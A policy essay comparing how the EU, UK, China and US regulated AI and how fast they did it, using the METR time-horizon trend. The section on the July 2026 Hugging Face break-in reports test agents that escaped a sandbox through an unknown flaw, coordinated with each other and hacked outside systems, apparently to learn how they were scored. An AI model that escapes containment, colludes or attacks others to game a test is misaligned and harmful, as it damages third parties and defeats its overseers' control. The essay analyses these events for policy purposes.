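### The European Union

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Sorting by use works when a product has one purpose, but a general-purpose model can write a poem, screen a job applicant or search for a flaw in a computer network, and its developer may not know how a customer will use it.

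ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the gap obvious. The member states had already begun to discuss general-purpose AI, and in June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text with separate duties for the companies that build such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, but negotiators reached a deal in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change that number without a new law, so this part of the Act is easier to update than the rest as the technology changes.

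The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules were to apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. A code of practice explaining how developers can comply was due in May 2025 but appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties began.

The high-risk rules have slipped much further. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. It wanted the new dates to depend on when those standards were finished. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which give companies more certainty but apply whether or not the standards are finished. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the change as a step towards a more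 competitive Europe. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The new dates are in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Duty | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
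| High-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |
| National "sandboxes" where companies can test AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |

The amendment did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. It added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU delayed rules on harms it had foreseen in 2021 but responded quickly to one that had recently caused a public outcry.

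### The United Kingdom

In March 2023 the British government decided against an AI law and asked existing regulators to apply general principles. To build expertise, it announced a taskforce on advanced models that April. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, the same month Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The institute tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. Labour won the 2024 election, kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new government also promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to create them.

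Britain's National Security Risk Assessment is less well suited to AI because it considers emerging risks only two years ahead. It also leaves out any risk assessed as less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. That rule alone need not exclude an AI catastrophe, since Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over a century works out at about 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the minimum. The two-year limit is the greater obstacle, because a danger officials expected in 2032 would not enter the assessment until 2030, which might be too late to train specialists or negotiate with other countries.

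British officials have partly made up for this elsewhere. The government has published scenarios for AI in 2030, though without specifying what the state would need to do in them. In 2026 it assessed 23 national response capabilities and, for the first time, had outsiders challenge the results, similar to the "red teams" Hallett recommended. But the risk register still treats AI as something that worsens other dangers, not as a possible emergency in itself.

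### China

The Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI had the longest time horizon. Unlike the Asilomar principles, published the same year, it set dates for its goals. China was to match the world's leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set legal targets: rules and ethical norms in some areas by 2020, an initial system of AI laws and safety assessment by 2025, and a more complete one by 2030.

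The Chinese rules that followed were narrower and came out one at a time. Regulations on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on synthetic images, audio and video in January 2023. Regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and a softer final version took effect in August. The draft had required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and also exempted research and systems that companies do not offer to the Chinese public.

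A general AI law has proved harder. The State Council put one on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, but it was absent from the 2025 plans. The legislature instead added a short provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the provision took effect in January 2026, so China only partly met its 2025 target. The generative AI rules mostly cover what chatbots tell the public, and one of their purposes was censorship. A government can regulate quickly without preparing for advanced AI. For example, an exemption for systems that companies use internally would leave out a laboratory's own research agents.

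### Months of lawmaking and the speed of AI

A measure of technical change makes the pacing problem easier to assess. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half of the time. In 2025 METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about 4.3 months. The table shows how many doublings, at both rates, would fit into the time each rule took.

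| Rule | Period | Months | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 4.3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | Draft in April 2023 to application in August 2023 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| EU amendment of the AI Act | Proposal in November 2025 to entry into force in July 2026 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| California's law on advanced models (SB 53) | Introduction in January 2025 to application in January 2026 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
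| EU rules for general-purpose models | Parliament's text in June 2023 to enforcement in August 2026 | 37.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal in April 2021 to application in December 2027 | 79.4 | 11.3 | 18.5 |

The last row should be read with the slower rate, since much of the period came before the faster trend began. The rules for general-purpose models give a cleaner comparison. METR estimated a time horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. At the faster rate, the calculation is:

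1. 37.6 months ÷ 4.3 months = 8.7 doublings.
2. 2^8.7 ≈ 420, so the time horizon grows about 420-fold.
3. 5 minutes × 420 = 2,100 minutes, or 35 hours.

The slower rate gives about three and a half hours, which is too short for models that often finish a day's work, so the faster rate is closer to what happened. AI systems could do a few minutes' work unaided when legislators began, and several working days' worth when legislators gained their enforcement powers.

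Slow drafting explains only part of this gap. The text became law less than 14 months after Parliament's vote. The other 24 months, nearly two-thirds of the total, were a waiting period that legislators chose to give companies and regulators time to prepare. Shorter waiting periods would therefore narrow the gap more than faster negotiations would, but they would leave companies less time to comply.

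Progress may also have sped up since the EU set its new dates. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 16-month delay to the high-risk rules leaves time for 3.7 doublings at 4.3 months each, or more than seven at twice that speed. The higher figure assumes that other companies improve as quickly as Anthropic, which METR's estimate does not establish.

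More doublings do not automatically make a law obsolete. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear right answers, so they are weak evidence of how quickly AI changes hospitals or courts. A duty to report serious incidents applies equally well to a model that works for five minutes and one that works for a week. The EU's rules have aged worst where their wording assumed a particular kind of product. The 2021 draft assumed AI with a single purpose, and the final text has a similar problem with AI that causes harm before its developer puts it on sale.

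### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what was meant to be a sealed environment. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests.

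If governments plan ahead, they should have had some of the powers they needed before the break-in. The table lists the main official responses.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Binding on companies? | In place before the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2 | EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin | Yes | Yes, legislators set the date in 2024 |
| August 24 | EU sends its first formal requests for information | Yes, with fines for misleading answers | The law was; the requests were not |
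| September 29 | US accord with developers | No | No |
| By October 4 | US Federal Trade Commission opens an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR | It can demand documents | Yes, under its general powers |
| October 4 | Super Intelligence Force | No | No |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards | A court will decide | The state used existing powers to sue |

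Almost every response with legal force used existing powers, while the new American measures were voluntary. The EU's powers are the clearest case of planning ahead. From August 2 its AI Office could demand documents, test models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Legislators had agreed to these powers more than two years before they knew what the first emergency would be. The timing was lucky, because if a similar break-in had happened a year earlier, the AI Office would have had no means of enforcement.

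The AI Office used its new powers after 22 days. It sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, had found the office very cooperative before August but thought it now expected companies to be ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. On September 11 a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the EU could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

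According to Euronext, OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about the incidents before the public knew. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office later found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. This is some evidence for using legal powers rather than relying on voluntary disclosure, since a government without such powers could have requested the missing documents but not required them.

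The EU may still lack authority over what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. This made sense when the main danger came from what customers did with a finished product, but it fits poorly when a developer's own agents can attack another company during a test. The exemption may not help OpenAI much, however, because its flagship model took part in the break-in.

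In 2026, new policy in Washington twice followed alarming events. The June order came after Claude Mythos, and the September accord came after the July break-in. Members of Congress also proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down their models in an emergency, according to Tech Policy Press. The US AI testing centre should have been the government's main source of expertise, but its director had resigned in July and it had stopped publishing its findings.

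### What companies lobbied for

AI companies have tried to shape these rules from early on, and several outcomes matched what they wanted. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that they should not treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, according to documents that Time magazine published the next year, and the final Act does not treat them that way. In 2023 the French start-up Mistral argued against binding rules for models, and the French government took a similar position in the negotiations. The companies mostly lost on this point, since the Act contains such rules.

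California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each.

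The industry has also had clear defeats. In 2025 several large technology companies supported a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That August, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. That sum is ten times the annual budget of the US AI testing centre. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

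It is hard to tell how much this lobbying changed. Politico called the shorter American review period the industry's "latest victory", but Trump said he was worried about losing the lead over China, and that worry would have led him to the same decision without any lobbying. Companies use the China argument too, so a politician may sincerely hold a view that lobbyists helped to spread. Companies do not always want less government. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support, and a well-staffed centre could reassure OpenAI's customers without restricting what the company sells.

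### Turnover, expertise, rivalry and uncertainty

The revoked 2023 order is the best evidence that changes of government disrupt planning. However, executive orders are particularly easy to undo, and Biden used one because Congress had not acted. Britain's institute changed little except its name after the governing party changed, so even a body with no legal powers can survive a change of government. Such changes also cannot explain the American centre's troubles in 2026, which all happened under one president.

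Lack of expertise has been a problem mainly for the EU. In spring 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, roughly one for each of the more than 30 companies to be questioned, and the largest companies each have thousands of employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the office as enforcement began. Unfinished technical standards also contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules. The shortage of expertise has not stopped the AI Office from sending requests for information, but it may matter more when the office has to assess the answers or test a model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office can appoint independent experts for such tests, which would help if there are enough experts who do not already work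 for the companies.

Rivalry between states appears openly in the American record. Quaggin, in *Trump’s AI order seeks security safeguards without slowing race with China*, described the June order as stopping short of mandatory review. But China adopted binding rules for generative AI in 2023, while it was trying to catch up with the United States, so the rivalry does not prevent all regulation. It seems to discourage rules that would slow research, and China's exemption for research is consistent with that. Competition also influenced the EU, whose leaders wanted to reduce burdens on European companies, although Europe's main concern was economic rather than military.

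Uncertainty explains the EU's mistake in 2021 better than any of these. Few people then expected chatbots to become the most important AI product, and a legislature with perfect incentives could easily have made the same error. Uncertainty also gives a government good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it should make that government want more information. It is therefore a poor explanation for revoking a duty to report safety tests, leaving a testing body without a permanent head or halting its publications. The administration's opposition to regulation, industry influence or neglect would explain those decisions better, but the evidence does not clearly show how much each contributed.

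None of the explanations fits all four governments. Elections are a weak general explanation, since China also failed to complete its planned AI law. All four governments acted soonest when a product or an incident had already attracted attention, as voters and politicians did with floods.

### Was slow or light regulation the right choice?

The EU's rewriting of the AI Act can be used to argue for slow legislation as well as against it. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft within a year, the law would have contained detailed duties for the wrong kinds of AI and nothing on general-purpose models. Because negotiations took longer, legislators could correct the text after ChatGPT appeared, which supports the case for patience in Collingridge's dilemma.

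Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. She called the changes in the 2026 amendment "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had only given itself more time. If she is right, the delay is a poor compromise, because companies must still prepare for duties that may change again while the public goes without whatever protection the rules offer. Supporters of the delay can reply that applying the rules before the standards existed would have been worse, because companies would have paid for advice on requirements that nobody had fully specified.

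Defenders of the American approach can argue that the known incidents have done limited damage so far, while a badly designed rule might delay useful AI for years. This argument is weaker if later incidents are likely to do more damage. Defenders can also point out, less convincingly, that the strongest AI models are American and that companies disclosed the July incidents themselves. Neither fact is strong evidence that light regulation was right, because American companies also have more money and computing power than their rivals, and California law already required large developers to report critical incidents to the state.

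A government can regulate AI lightly and still prepare for it by paying for testing, requiring reports of serious incidents and planning for emergencies. Narayanan and Kapoor support much of this preparation. Britain took roughly this approach when it chose to create a testing institute instead of passing a law. The US government's record is harder to defend on these grounds because it weakened its sources of information as well as its rules.

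Institutions have also moved fast when they wanted to. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT four months after its release and let it return about four weeks later, once OpenAI had made changes. Britain opened an institute seven months after announcing a taskforce. The EU passed its 2026 amendment in just over eight months, compared with 39 months for the original Act. Delays are easier to agree on than new duties, but the ban on sexual images in the same amendment shows that the EU can also add a prohibition quickly if the harm is obvious and few people will defend the product. All these actions were narrow or easy to reverse, and no government has yet passed a broad AI law at that speed.

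### How much a recent record can settle

The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models four months ago, so it is too early to tell whether the AI Office's requests will change how companies test their agents. Comparing countries, for example by their number of accidents, will not easily show the effect either, because OpenAI and Anthropic build the same models for customers in Europe, America and Britain. If European rules make a company more careful, people in the other countries benefit too.

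The dates are good evidence of the order of events, which is enough to reject some simple claims. The EU's powers were already in law when the break-in happened, so governments can plan for AI before an emergency. China's long-range plan did not produce the promised laws on time, so having such a plan is no guarantee. But four governments and one widely publicised emergency are too few to estimate how often this kind of planning works, or to separate the effect of a country's institutions from the views of whoever was in office.

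The record contains no catastrophe that a government prevented or failed to prevent. An agent breaking into a company's servers tests whether officials can obtain documents and ask informed questions, but not whether they could contain a system that was copying itself across many countries. Containment would require technical skill and international cooperation that governments have not had to demonstrate in any of the measures since July.
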